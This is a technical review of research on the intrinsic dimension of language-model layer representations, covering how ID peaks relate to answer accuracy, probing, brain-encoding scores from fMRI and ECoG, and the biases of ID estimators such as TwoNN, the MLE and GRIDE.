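Joshi and colleagues measured how early a model reaches its answer. At each layer, they applied the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream, as if the network ended there, and checked how often the result was the correct choice. On MMLU, the sharpest increase in accuracy always followed the ID peak. On COPA, a test of causal reasoning, the peak was sharp and accuracy rose as the ID fell. The ID peak appeared only when a model performed well above the baseline.

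They conclude that the representation becomes compressed just before the model commits to an answer. This agrees with Doimo and colleagues' finding that representations are organised by answer only after the peak. It is also compatible with abstract processing at the peak, since a model presumably has to analyse a question before answering it.

The timing is less precise than it sounds, because the ID peak is in the feed-forward outputs, whereas the accuracy comes from the residual stream. The unembedding also decodes an answer only in the form the last layer uses, so an earlier layer could contain the answer in a form that only a trained probe would detect. And the paper describes the MMLU science questions as having a flatter ID profile with "no prominent compression phase", which is hard to reconcile with a sharp jump in accuracy after a peak.

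Simple arithmetic gave a different pattern. Joshi and colleagues asked Pythia models questions such as "What is 12 plus 30?" and measured the ID of the residual stream. In the larger models, accuracy began to rise immediately after the ID reached a minimum. They stress that the evidence is correlational. If a minimum can also come just before an answer appears, a peak can't be a general sign that one is about to.

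### Weak representations in the middle

Skean and colleagues (2025) studied compression using prompt entropy, the matrix entropy of a single prompt's token vectors, instead of ID. They found that it falls towards the middle of a transformer and then rises again, according to Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. Skean and colleagues argue that the low-entropy layers in the middle have the strongest representations. A layer can have low prompt entropy and still have a high ID across many texts.

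Rizwan and colleagues tested whether these middle layers represent meaning best. They used Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without instruction tuning, and two models trained to produce text embeddings. Their first test used sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. For instance, the original "A dog chases a cat" could have the paraphrase "A cat flees from a dog" and the distractor "A cat chases a dog". A layer succeeds if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

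With mean-pooled vectors, success at telling paraphrases from distractors often dipped in the middle layers before recovering, while with last-token vectors it levelled off or improved slowly over the same layers. Only later layers were more reliable. Even the embedding models, which were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, struggled when it changed only an attribute or a relation.

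The middle layers did not retain the wording well either. Linear probes trained to identify the token at each position were accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around the middle, then partly recovered. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that surface form fades before the model has fully organised the meaning. They place the weak region at 40 to 60% of the depth, which includes the layers with the lowest entropy and those just after.

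This contradicts Skean and colleagues' account, and the difference between probes and neighbours does not explain the contradiction. Rizwan and colleagues also ran a standard set of embedding tasks, some of which compare distances directly and some of which train a linear classifier. Performance dipped in the middle layers on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity. It stayed flat on reranking and improved unevenly on clustering, so the weakness does not affect every use of the vectors.

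Low entropy may not cause the dip. One of the embedding models, KaLM, lets each token attend to the whole text instead of only to earlier tokens. KaLM had a similar dip even though its entropy stayed roughly constant across the layers.

The study did not measure ID, so it bears only indirectly on the peak. In a 32-layer model, 40 to 60% of the depth is about layers 13 to 19. This range is the later part of the peak in most of Cheng and colleagues' models, and their classifiers for sentiment and toxicity remained accurate there. The two studies used different models and tasks, but if the dip also occurs in Cheng and colleagues' five models, an abstract representation does not simply form at the peak and persist.

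### Evidence for a compact middle stage

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that models turn words into reusable rules in the middle layers, and that these layers have a low intrinsic dimension. They mainly studied Qwen3-8B and report the same overall pattern in four other models.

To test for rules, the team wrote word sequences that follow a pattern such as ABBA. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow the same pattern but have no words in common. They trained a linear probe to recognise the pattern in sequences from one vocabulary, then tested it on sequences from a second. The probe read only what each layer adds to the residual stream, which makes it easier to see where the information enters. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, where a similar probe was worse at identifying the last visible word.

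The ID estimate comes from a different experiment, in which the model solved 50 school mathematics problems. For each problem, the team collected the vector at the last position for up to 30 generated tokens, so the cloud has at most 1,500 points, many of them from successive steps of the same solution. The MLE with 20 neighbours gave a lower ID in the middle layers. This need not conflict with Cheng and colleagues' peak, because their cloud contains thousands of unrelated texts. The lower ID also does not show that the rules themselves occupy few dimensions, because the cloud did not include the word patterns.

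In Zhang and colleagues' interventions, subtracting a middle layer's contribution changed the updates of later layers more than subtracting an outer layer's contribution did. This supports a middle stage of some kind, but it would do so whether the ID there was high or low.

Cho and colleagues' results also seem to favour low-ID layers. They estimated ID with the MLE, using 5 to 20 neighbours, on the vectors for correct and incorrect answers. The ID was highest at about 10 to 20% of the depth. It fell from between 20 and 55 in the early layers to between 8 and 12 at the layer where the correctness probe worked best. But the correlation between ID and probe performance was only −0.43, so ID accounts for 18% of the variation. Depth could produce this correlation, because ID falls and correctness becomes easier to read in deeper layers. Cho and colleagues conclude that the orientation of the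 useful directions matters more than the number of dimensions.

### The rise towards the output

In many language models, the ID rises again near the end. All five of Cheng and colleagues' models have a second peak, and in Doimo and colleagues' zero-shot setting the ID increases again in the last layers. The rise is extreme for Mistral in Cho and colleagues' data, from 25 at layer 25 to over 80 at layers 30 to 32. The correctness probe for Mistral worked best at layer 23, before this rise. On ordinary text, however, Cheng and colleagues found that Mistral's second peak was lower than its first. Cho and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of the model, different texts, and a different estimator, any of which could contribute to the difference.

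Cho and colleagues suggest that Mistral's representations expand in preparation for choosing a token from the vocabulary. They did not test this directly, but the effect of examples in the prompt is consistent with the idea. A few solved multiple-choice questions indicate that the next token should be one of four letters, so the last layers have far fewer possibilities to distinguish than in ordinary text, where the next token can be any of thousands of words. With such prompts, Doimo and colleagues found that the ID gradually decayed towards the output instead of rising. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that adding examples lowered the ID of the last layer's feed-forward outputs.

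Information about particular words also returns late in the network. The performance of Rizwan and colleagues' token probes partly recovered after the middle, as did that of Cheng and colleagues' probes for the words in a sentence. If the late rise in ID reflects the choice of specific words, a high ID can accompany concrete as well as abstract content. OLMo's two equally high peaks would then occur at stages with different functions.

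### Which claims are compatible

The studies disagree less about any one property than about "meaning" in general, because they measured different properties:

| Work | Property | Test | Strongest layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doimo and colleagues, five examples | Subject of a question | Clusters | 9 to 16% of the depth |
| Valeriani and colleagues, Llama-2-70B | Sentiment | Nearest neighbours | About 30% |
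| Cheng and colleagues | Grammar, meaning, sentiment | Trained probes | Often from within the peak onwards |
| Zhang and colleagues | Abstract word patterns | Linear probes on layer updates | Middle |
| Cho and colleagues, models with at least 1 billion parameters | Correctness of an answer | Linear probes | 46 to 75% |
| Doimo and colleagues, fine-tuned | Chosen answer | Clusters | Second half |
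| Rizwan and colleagues | Several embedding tasks | Distances and linear classifiers | Usually the last few, not always the final one |

Most of these results could be true of a single network. The early layers could group texts by topic, and grammar and sentiment could become decodable at the peak. Sentiment could then dominate the distances between texts for a few layers, and the answer could appear later. Cheng and colleagues would then be right about where abstract information first becomes available, and Valeriani and colleagues about where some of it most strongly affects which texts are neighbours.

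The claim that abstract processing begins only in the low-dimensional layers conflicts with the probe results. It also conflicts with Valeriani and colleagues' own protein data, in which information about a protein's distant relatives already grows during the peak.

Two other pairs of claims conflict when applied to the same model and task. A classifier's accuracy cannot both stay high and dip after the peak, so either Cheng and colleagues' result or Rizwan and colleagues' does not generalise. Similarly, the lowest-entropy layers cannot have both the strongest representations, as Skean and colleagues argue, and some of the weakest.

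Choosing layers from the ID profile alone also seems unworkable for language models. Even if shared wording explains the early topic clusters, the best layer for judging correctness can be far from the best layer for sentiment, and a rule that always picks the first ID minimum cannot find both.

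## Do brain recordings single out the same layers?

The layer that looks best for meaning depends on which label or task a researcher picks. Brain recordings provide a test that doesn't need a label. Researchers record a person's brain activity during a story, run the transcript through a language model, and check how well each layer's vectors predict the recording. Middle layers usually predict it best. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, credits Toneva and Wehbe with the original finding and describes repeated replications. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) reports the same pattern for people in conversation, both when they speak and when they listen. One proposed explanation is that ID peaks in the middle layers.

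### How an encoding model works

*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) uses functional MRI (fMRI) recordings of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcast stories. fMRI tracks blood oxygen, a delayed sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The scanner took an image every two seconds, giving about 33,000 images per person.

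For each word in a story, they gave a language model that word and at least 256 tokens of context, took one layer's vector, and resampled the sequence of vectors to match the scanner's timing. They then predicted the signal of each voxel $v$ with a linear map:

$$\hat y_v(t) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{4} w_{v,\tau} \cdot x_\ell(t-\tau)$$

Here $x_\ell(t)$ is layer $\ell$'s resampled vector at image $t$, and the four delays cover the 2 to 8 seconds that blood flow takes to respond. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, this map has 16,384 weights per voxel, so it was fitted with ridge regression, which penalises large weights to limit overfitting. The encoding score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals on stories held out from the fitting.

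They estimated ID on short passages from the Pile rather than on the podcast stories, so peculiarities of the stories can't explain a match between the ID profile and the encoding scores.

### Composition and prediction

Cheng and Antonello tested three OPT models and Pythia-6.9B. After adjusting ID for vector length, they found a correlation of 0.85 between ID and average encoding score across the layers of the OPT models. Within each of the four models, the correlation averaged over voxels was between 0.85 and 0.96.

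They also measured how well each layer could predict the next token, using a linear map trained to convert that layer's vector into the form the last layer uses. In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, the encoding score was highest at layer 17, where the prediction error began to fall sharply. The representations before the ID peak also differed markedly from those after it.

Cheng and Antonello propose that the model works in two phases. In the composition phase, layers combine words into an increasingly rich description of the text, which raises both ID and encoding score. In the prediction phase, layers narrow that description to what is needed to predict the next token, which lowers both.

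The boundary is clearest in OPT, because Pythia's prediction error falls more gradually. The account also doesn't explain the second ID peak that many language models have near the output. The two researchers report that the best encoding layer moves earlier as models grow, but later fMRI results for OPT show it at 67%, 71% and 73% of the depth, from the smallest model to the largest.

They repeated the measurements on nine training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. ID and encoding scores had a correlation of 0.94 across all layers and checkpoints. The ID peak moved during training and ended up at layer 13, where the encoding score also peaked. They argue that layer index alone can't explain the correlation, because the peak moved while the order of the layers stayed the same.

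Training could still shape both curves without either depending on the other, and the correlation of 0.94 is partly due to both quantities growing with training. A stricter test would check whether the two peaks are at the same layer in every copy, especially the early copies in which the ID peak is at a different layer.

### More models and a second kind of recording

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello extended the comparison to six language models and three speech models, which process sound instead of text. They also added electrocorticography (ECoG), which uses electrodes on the brain itself, with recordings from nine people who listened to a 30-minute podcast. The table shows the layer at which each measure was highest:

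| Model | Layers | ID | fMRI score | ECoG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 15 | 17 | 15 |
| OPT-13B | 40 | 25 | 29 | 24 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| WavLM-base-plus (speech) | 12 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| WavLM-large (speech) | 24 | 20 | 19 | 22 |
| Whisper-large (speech) | 32 | 30 | 32 | 31 |

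Across the language models, the rank correlation between ID and encoding score was 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for ECoG. Surprisal correlated more weakly with encoding score, at −0.63 and −0.31, where −1 would be a perfect match. When the team used both measures to predict fMRI scores across all nine models, surprisal contributed nothing beyond ID. The team concludes that layers predict brain activity well because they represent abstract meaning, not because they are good at predicting the next word.

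The paper calls WavLM-base-plus the "lone exception", with a correlation of −0.14 for fMRI. But Pythia-160M's correlation of 0.33 was not statistically significant either, even though its ID and fMRI scores peak at the same layer.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports a more serious exception. Middle layers again predicted brain activity best, with recordings from Chinese, English and French. ID peaked at the tenth layer, but neither the ID profile nor the surprisal profile matched the brain scores.

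### Smooth curves correlate easily

In a satirical demonstration, the neuroscientist Guido Meijer found that the activity of 70% of recorded mouse neurons correlated with the price of cryptocurrency (described in The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*). Two unrelated quantities that both change slowly often appear linked because successive measurements are not independent. This dependence reduces the effective number of observations behind a correlation (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019, *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*).

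Successive layers have the same problem, since each layer's vector includes everything in the one before. For example, two parabolas over 24 layers have a correlation of 0.82 if they peak at layers 12 and 14, and 0.95 if their peaks are one layer apart. A high correlation within a single model therefore shows little more than that both curves rise and then fall, with peaks at nearby layers. A permutation test, which the brain studies use to judge significance, solves this only if the permuted curves are as smooth as the originals.

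The positions of the peaks are better evidence. Across the nine models in the table, the ID peak lies between 33% and 94% of the model's depth, and its relative depth has a correlation of about 0.95 with that of the layer that best predicts fMRI responses. This best layer is near the end in Whisper and a third of the way through in Pythia-160M, so middle layers don't simply predict the brain best in every network. But the nine models come from only four families, and models in the same family tend to peak at similar depths, so there are fewer than nine independent cases.

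Other checks in the 2026 paper do not address the problem of smooth curves. Testing more listeners helps little, because every listener's scores are compared with the same ID profile. Halving or doubling GRIDE's neighbourhood size barely moved most of the peaks, but this shows only that the ID profile is stable. The comparison with surprisal is also too weak a test. Surprisal falls steadily with depth in the language models, so almost any hump-shaped measure would match a hump-shaped encoding curve better. A fairer analysis would include depth and its square as predictors and test whether ID still contributes.

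Another option is to adapt a method described in The Transmitter, in which researchers pair the brain activity from one session with the behaviour from another. One could rescale all the models to the same depth and compare each model's ID profile with the encoding curves of other models. If the link is real, a model's ID profile should match its own encoding curve better than it matches the other models' curves.

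### Does a higher dimension help any regression?

A linear map can use only the directions in which a layer's vectors vary. More directions might improve the map's predictions even if the model has little else in common with the brain.

In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) illustrate this with a simulation. They suppose that natural images vary along many directions, and that the brain and a model each represent some of them. The more directions a model represents, the more likely it is to share some with the brain by chance. High-dimensional models should therefore predict neural activity better even if the brain's representation is low-dimensional.

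Among 568 layers from image networks, those with a higher linear dimension better predicted activity recorded in high-level visual areas of monkeys and people. This held even among networks compared at the same layer, so neither depth nor vector length can explain it. It also held in a direct comparison of the distances between images, which requires no fitted weights, so the benefit is not limited to regression.

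Regression scores can depend heavily on how many features the regression can use. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) predicted fMRI responses to films from text descriptions. Keeping 128 dimensions of the descriptions instead of 64 improved the predictions substantially and made them significant across most of the cortex. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* goes further, arguing that such scores mainly reveal the biases of linear regression. A related problem affects predictions of human behaviour. In the simulations of *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), flexible linear fitting identified the correct model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of trials, partly because of the features' effective dimensionality.

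These results concern linear dimension, which can differ from ID. In the OPT models, the participation ratio follows the encoding scores about as well as ID does. In Pythia-6.9B, it generally rises with depth, and its correlation with the scores is −0.05. But the number of principal components needed to cover 99% of the variance in Pythia correlates with the scores at 0.86, so extra linear directions could still provide an advantage.

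The random features that Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello built show that a high ID alone isn't enough to predict fMRI well. Features with a higher ID always predicted fMRI better, but the score levelled off at about 0.04 once the ID passed 150, whereas the best layers of the trained models scored above 0.1 with a lower ID. The experiment doesn't show how much extra dimensions help when the features are already meaningful. Testing that would require comparing representations that contain the same information but differ in ID.

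The auditory cortex provides another control. Language models predict some voxels near the primary auditory cortex fairly well, but the prediction scores for those voxels don't follow ID across layers. If a high ID improved every regression, it should have improved these too. The link with ID is strongest in the frontal and temporal areas that process language, which fits the explanation based on abstract meaning.

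Neither of these controls equalises the number of useful linear directions across layers. Researchers could do that by reducing every layer to the same number of principal components, rescaling them to equal variance, and repeating the regression. If the encoding peak remained, the peak layers' advantage would have to come from what the directions represent.

### Pictures instead of stories

Bavaresco and colleagues studied fMRI recordings of eight people looking at 906 photographs without captions. They ran captions of the photographs through language models and used the resulting vectors to predict activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies or places.

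They compared the scores with ID in the two models that predicted brain activity best. Encoding scores peaked at layers 26 to 29 in Qwen3 Embedding and layers 31 to 35 in KaLM Embedding, both immediately after the last stretch of high ID. Layers just after that stretch also best matched people's judgements of which photographs looked similar. The researchers suggest that high-ID layers build the abstract information that then helps predict brain activity. On this reading, the most useful layers come after the peak, whereas in the story experiments they are at or within a few layers of it.

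The relation also depends on the brain area and the measure. When the team compared distances between captions with distances between brain responses, Qwen3 matched the face and body areas best at layer 24, but the place areas at layer 31. In KaLM, the place areas matched best at layer 46, long after the high-ID stretch. The ID estimate used six captions of every photograph, so at small neighbourhood sizes it may mostly reflect different ways of describing the same picture.

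Among vision models, the relation between ID and brain prediction can be negative. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, compared whole models instead of the layers within one model. They estimated each model's ID with the MLE, mostly using 100 neighbours, and used its vectors to predict brain responses to photographs. Models with a lower ID better predicted the responses of a body-selective brain area, agreed more with other models, and classified images more accurately. The researchers first reduced every model's vectors to 300 principal components, so a difference in the number of predictors can't explain the result.

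This is compatible with the positive relation across layers, because a network's ID could peak in the layers that best predict the brain even if better networks have a lower ID in their final representation. It is also compatible with Elmoznino and Bonner's results, since they measured linear dimension. Yu and colleagues also found that larger models and models trained on more images had both a lower ID and higher brain scores, so a low ID may simply mark a better-trained model.

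They conclude that small neighbourhoods matter most, but the evidence is less clear for brain scores than for the other measures. When they compared network designs, they used the neighbourhood size that performed best in each analysis, which was 50 neighbours for agreement between models and for accuracy, but 1,000 for brain scores.

### Training a model on brain data

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello fine-tuned the speech model WavLM-base-plus on brain recordings. They trained a separate copy, up to its ninth layer, for each of the three fMRI listeners, and the encoding score, ID and semantic content rose in every copy. They measured semantic content by how well the layer's vectors predicted a standard set of numbers representing the current word's meaning.

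They treat this as causal evidence that better brain prediction enriches meaning and raises the ID. But training on brain recordings changes many things at once, and the ID at that layer was estimated from only the first and second nearest neighbours. Training another copy on mismatched recordings would show how much of the increase comes from fitting a large, noisy signal.

A second experiment, reported in the appendix, weakens the link with ID. The team trained the same layer to match the language model Llama-3-8B's representations of the same input. Encoding scores and semantic content again improved in the middle layers, but ID did not rise. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that a high ID is "necessary but not sufficient" for good brain prediction.

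*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes the opposite intervention, in which language models were trained to predict brain activity poorly while still modelling the same text well. The models became worse at language tasks, especially those that depend on meaning and grammar, which supports the connection between brain prediction and meaning. Estimating ID before and after this training would show whether the peak shrinks as those abilities decline.

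## How much does the curve depend on the estimator and the neighbourhood size?

Different claims about ID profiles depend on different features of the curve. The claim that a layer's point cloud has about 20 dimensions depends on the estimated value. The claim that a model expands its representations and then compresses them depends only on the curve's shape, and matching the ID peak to the layer that best predicts brain activity depends only on the peak's location. An estimator can get every value wrong and still put the peak at the right layer, so the values, the shape and the peak location need separate tests.

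### Why estimates are often too low

TwoNN, the MLE and GRIDE all assume that a point's nearest neighbours are close to it compared with the size of the whole cloud. This assumption is hard to satisfy in high dimensions. Suppose $N$ points evenly fill a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1. A smaller ball of radius $r$ around the centre holds a fraction $r^d$ of the points, so it holds one point on average when $r = N^{-1/d}$. The table gives this distance for 5,000 points, along with the fraction of the ball's volume that lies within 0.1 of its surface.

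| Dimension | Distance from the centre to the nearest point | Volume within 0.1 of the surface |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.43 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.65 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.84 | 99.5% |

With 5,000 points in 20 dimensions, the point nearest to the centre is about two thirds of the way to the surface. In ten dimensions, that distance is 0.43. Matching it in 20 dimensions would take 25 million points, the square of 5,000, because the required number of points grows exponentially with the dimension.

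The last column matters because a point near the cloud's surface has too few neighbours on one side, as Binnie and colleagues explain. As a ball around such a point grows, a larger share of it lies outside the cloud, so the number of points inside grows more slowly than $r^d$. The second neighbour then tends to be too far away relative to the first, which makes the estimate too low.

Schulte and Rügamer measured the estimators' error on point clouds of known dimension. They drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of increasing dimension, with 20 datasets per dimension, and ran TwoNN and the MLE with 20 neighbours. Both estimates fell further below the true value as the dimension rose, and changing the number of neighbours in the MLE did not fix this. They also placed a 50-dimensional ball in ambient spaces of increasing dimension. The estimates stayed too low but hardly changed, so the number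 of coordinates in the vectors does not cause the error.

In Schulte and Rügamer's second test, the error depends on the cloud's true dimension, not on the number of entries in its vectors. The bias is therefore not more worrying just because modern networks use vectors with thousands of entries, as Schulte and Rügamer suggest. If the true ID of a language model's layer is close to the tens that most studies report, the bias is probably moderate. TwoNN also returned far higher values for Ansuini and colleagues' artificial Gaussian cloud, so the low values for real layers don't come from an upper limit on what the estimator can return.

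Estimators don't always underestimate the dimension either. Binnie and colleagues give the example of a sphere extended along one extra direction, like a cylinder, where the share of volume near the edge is the same in any dimension. They also tested the MLE on 2,500 points from the six-dimensional set of all rotations of four-dimensional space, written as 4 × 4 matrices. As they increased the number of neighbours to 50, the estimate settled above 6, whereas it settled below 6 for the same number of points on a six-dimensional sphere.

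### How the bias changes a peak

An estimator that underestimates more as the dimension grows can flatten a profile's peak without moving it. For example, a made-up estimator that returns $40d/(40+d)$ for a cloud of true dimension $d$ would give 8 for a dimension of 10 and 20 for a dimension of 40. If the true dimension rose from 10 to 40 across the layers and fell back to 10, the estimate would peak at the right layer, but at 2.5 times its starting value instead of four times.

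More generally, if a higher true dimension always gives a higher estimate, the bias doesn't change how the layers rank by dimension. It can flatten a peak, but it can't create one or move its maximum.

Even so, a very strong bias can make the maximum hard to find. For true dimensions of 200 and 210, the made-up estimator would return 33.3 and 33.6. TwoNN's standard error at that level is about 0.3 with 10,000 points, so either layer could appear higher by chance. This is less likely if the errors at the two layers largely cancel, as they may when both estimates use the same texts.

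The edges of a peak are more sensitive to estimator bias than its maximum. Cheng and colleagues place the end of a peak where the fall in ID starts to slow. If the true dimension drops from 36 to 30 and then to 24.5, the fall has started to slow, but the made-up estimator would show a drop from 18.9 to 17.1 and then to 15.2, which seems to be speeding up. A claim that some change in function begins "at the end of the peak" is therefore less secure than a claim about the layer with the highest ID.

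All of this assumes that the bias depends only on the true dimension. That assumption can fail, because the sphere and the set of rotations have the same dimension and number of points but errors in opposite directions. If a point cloud resembled the sphere at one layer and the rotations at the next, the estimated ID would rise even though the true dimension had not changed.

The survey's benchmark points to the same risk. Distance-based estimators such as TwoNN, GRIDE and the MLE tended to do well on several curved clouds with 4 to 12 dimensions but struggled with a 20-dimensional Gaussian cloud. PCA within small neighbourhoods tended to do well on the Gaussian cloud but struggled with the curved ones. A transformer layer can change a cloud's curvature, density and edges at once, and nobody knows in advance which benchmark cloud a given layer's cloud will resemble. Schulte and Rügamer go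 further and argue from a theorem that the bias in real networks must differ between layers.

### When noise makes estimates too high

*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested estimators before applying them to small neural networks. The test clouds had 500 points on spheres with 1 to 8 dimensions, placed in a 32-dimensional space with a little random noise added in every direction. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of about 2 to 18, returning 18.7 for the one-dimensional sphere (a circle).

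A rough calculation shows how this could happen. On a circle of radius 1, 500 evenly spaced points are about 0.013 apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 along each of the 32 axes moves a typical point by about 0.28, more than 20 times that spacing. A point's nearest neighbours are then those that happened to receive similar noise, and they may come from quite different parts of the circle.

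Noise of this kind can also put the clouds in the wrong order of dimension. Overestimating a cloud of at most 8 dimensions by a factor of about 2 gives about 16 or less, which is lower than the 18.7 estimated for the circle. Before the test, Adly had set a limit of 50% on the average relative error. The estimators exceeded it, so Adly drew no conclusions from the networks' ID estimates.

Most ID profiles of transformers use many more points than this, but some of the clouds described earlier are not much larger, such as the roughly 1,200 words of one document or the up to 1,500 vectors from solutions to mathematics problems. Estimates from small samples can also be less reliable than standard formulas predict. On a ten-dimensional sphere, Binnie and colleagues expected the variance of an estimate to increase 8-fold when the sample shrank from 5,000 points to 625, but the median increase across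 their estimators was about 15-fold.

Small variations in many directions can have the same effect as random noise, although trained transformers don't add any. They affect low-dimensional clouds most, because the points in those clouds lie close together along the few directions with large variation. They would therefore raise the low parts of a profile more than its peak. Together with the underestimation of high dimensions, this would make a real peak look flatter than it is.

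The danger is greater if the amount of small variation changes with depth. A middle layer might add slight differences between texts in many directions without changing the overall arrangement of the points. Estimates from the first two neighbours would then peak at that layer, while estimates from more distant neighbours might not. Comparing profiles at several neighbourhood sizes can therefore show whether a peak reflects only small variation.

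An estimator that handles noise well on one test cloud may do badly on another. In the survey, local PCA and another estimator, MiND_ML, stayed accurate on a noisy ten-dimensional sphere in 11-dimensional space. With the same settings, a small amount of noise made them greatly overestimate the dimension of a six-dimensional sphere in the same space, which left more unused directions for the noise to fill. In a transformer with 4,096-dimensional vectors, a cloud of about 20 dimensions leaves thousands of such directions.

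### One neighbourhood size for every layer

For each model and text collection, Cheng and colleagues picked one pair of GRIDE ranks by eye and used it for all the layers. The table lists the rank of the nearer neighbour, $n_1$, for ordinary text and then for shuffled text. The farther neighbour always has twice that rank.

| Model | Bookcorpus | The Pile | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 32 / 128 | 64 / 128 | 64 / 16 |
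| Mistral | 64 / 128 | 128 / 256 | 64 / 32 |
| OLMo | 32 / 8 | 32 / 128 | 32 / 16 |
| OPT | 16 / 16 | 32 / 16 | 16 / 16 |
| Pythia | 32 / 32 | 32 / 64 | 32 / 16 |

For Llama on WikiText-103, the curve for ordinary text uses the 64th and 128th neighbours, while the curve for shuffled text uses the 16th and 32nd. The neighbour ranks differ between ordinary and shuffled text in 12 of the 15 cases.

This difference probably doesn't explain why shuffling removes most of the peak. Shuffled text got larger neighbourhoods in six cases and smaller ones in six, and the shuffled curves varied very little around their average even though $n_1$ ranged from 8 to 256. Comparing both kinds of text at the same ranks would still have been cleaner, especially for measuring exactly how much shuffling lowers the ID.

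Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of neighbourhood size by halving and doubling $n_1$ for each model. The profiles kept their shapes and their values changed very little. This is good evidence that the peak doesn't depend on using the 32nd neighbour instead of the 16th or the 64th.

But they had chosen the neighbourhood size because the estimate was stable around it, so the test was likely to succeed for the layers they had inspected. The test is more informative about the other layers, where the estimate could have been stable over a different range of scales. It also provides little evidence about much smaller neighbourhoods, since getting from the 32nd neighbour to the first takes five halvings.

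The test covers a narrow range of distances. Doubling the rank moves the neighbour about 12% farther away in a six-dimensional cloud but only about 3.5% farther in a 20-dimensional one, so the test changes the scale least at the peak, the part of the curve of most interest. In 20 dimensions, moving the neighbour twice as far away would take about a million ($2^{20}$) times as many neighbours. The test would therefore miss an effect that appears only at much larger distances, and with 10,000 texts, no choice of ranks could reveal one if the cloud is 20-dimensional at all those distances.

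All three versions of a profile also use the same texts and assume the same relation between volume and distance. If the cloud's edges make one estimate too low, they probably affect the other two as well, so an estimate can be stable across all three versions and still be wrong.

Schulte and Rügamer averaged over six pairs of ranks, extending the range down to the first two neighbours, and the average changed across layers in a fairly similar way in all three of their language models. This is stronger evidence for an early rise than for an exact peak layer, because an average can hide pairs of ranks that peak at different depths.

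By contrast, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello changed the neighbourhood size partway through the layers of speech models. This can be reasonable if the stable range of scales moves with depth, but it makes a rise or fall at the switch ambiguous. Changing the size can change the estimate even for the same point cloud, as it did for Denti and colleagues' noisy spiral. Plotting the estimates at both sizes for a few layers on either side of the switch would show how much of the change comes from the size.

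Halving or doubling the neighbourhood size barely moved most of that study's peaks, so the peak layer seems fairly robust to moderate changes, though the same limits apply as in Cheng and colleagues' test.

### Different estimators on the same layers

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* compares TwoNN and the MLE on the same hidden vectors. Each layer has about 1,800 vectors, one for each token in a random sample of Wikipedia passages. The table gives the highest estimate for each model, excluding the embedding layer.

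| Model | TwoNN | MLE | MLE higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 19.2 | 23.1 | 20% |
| OPT-125M | 19.5 | 25.0 | 28% |
| Pythia-160M | 21.7 | 27.0 | 24% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 20.2 | 27.0 | 34% |
| OPT-1.3B | 20.9 | 29.1 | 39% |
| Pythia-1B | 22.1 | 29.8 | 35% |

With both estimators, the ID rose towards the middle layers and then fell, and the two curves tracked each other closely from the first layer. The general shape is therefore more reliable than the values, which differ between the estimators by 20 to 39% at the peak.

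The choice of estimator also affects comparisons between models. The paper stresses that the TwoNN peaks are nearly the same at all model sizes. Within each family, the larger model's TwoNN peak is only 0.4 to 1.4 higher, and a single estimate has a standard error of about 0.5. With the MLE, the larger model's peak is 2.8 to 4.1 higher. The MLE results are closer to those of Cheng and colleagues, who used GRIDE and found that the peak rises with model size in Pythia, although they studied larger models and used one vector per text.

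The paper attributes the higher MLE values to a known bias in small samples. Averaging local estimates inflates the result by about 6% with 20 neighbours, and could produce the 39% gap only with about five. With more neighbours, part of the gap must have another cause. For example, the clouds may have a slightly different dimension at the distance of the first two neighbours than farther out, or the scattered points may violate the two estimators' assumptions to different degrees.

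At the embedding layer, the MLE gave much higher values and the two estimators disagreed. The paper attributes this to the nearly uniform distribution of the raw embedding vectors. Repeated words could also contribute in Pythia, where the same token has the same vector at every position before the first attention step. Whatever the cause, measuring the height of a peak from the embedding layer is unsafe, because the result would depend on the least reliable point of the curve. The first layer after the embedding is a better baseline.

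Joshi and colleagues used the MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE on their 28 models. They describe such estimates as noisy and "only a weaker estimate" of the underlying dimension. Most of their values lie between 5 and 37, for vectors with 768 to 4,096 entries. Agreement between the three methods would suggest that the results don't depend much on the number of neighbours or the way of averaging, but it would be weaker evidence for the assumptions the methods share, such as a constant density around each point.

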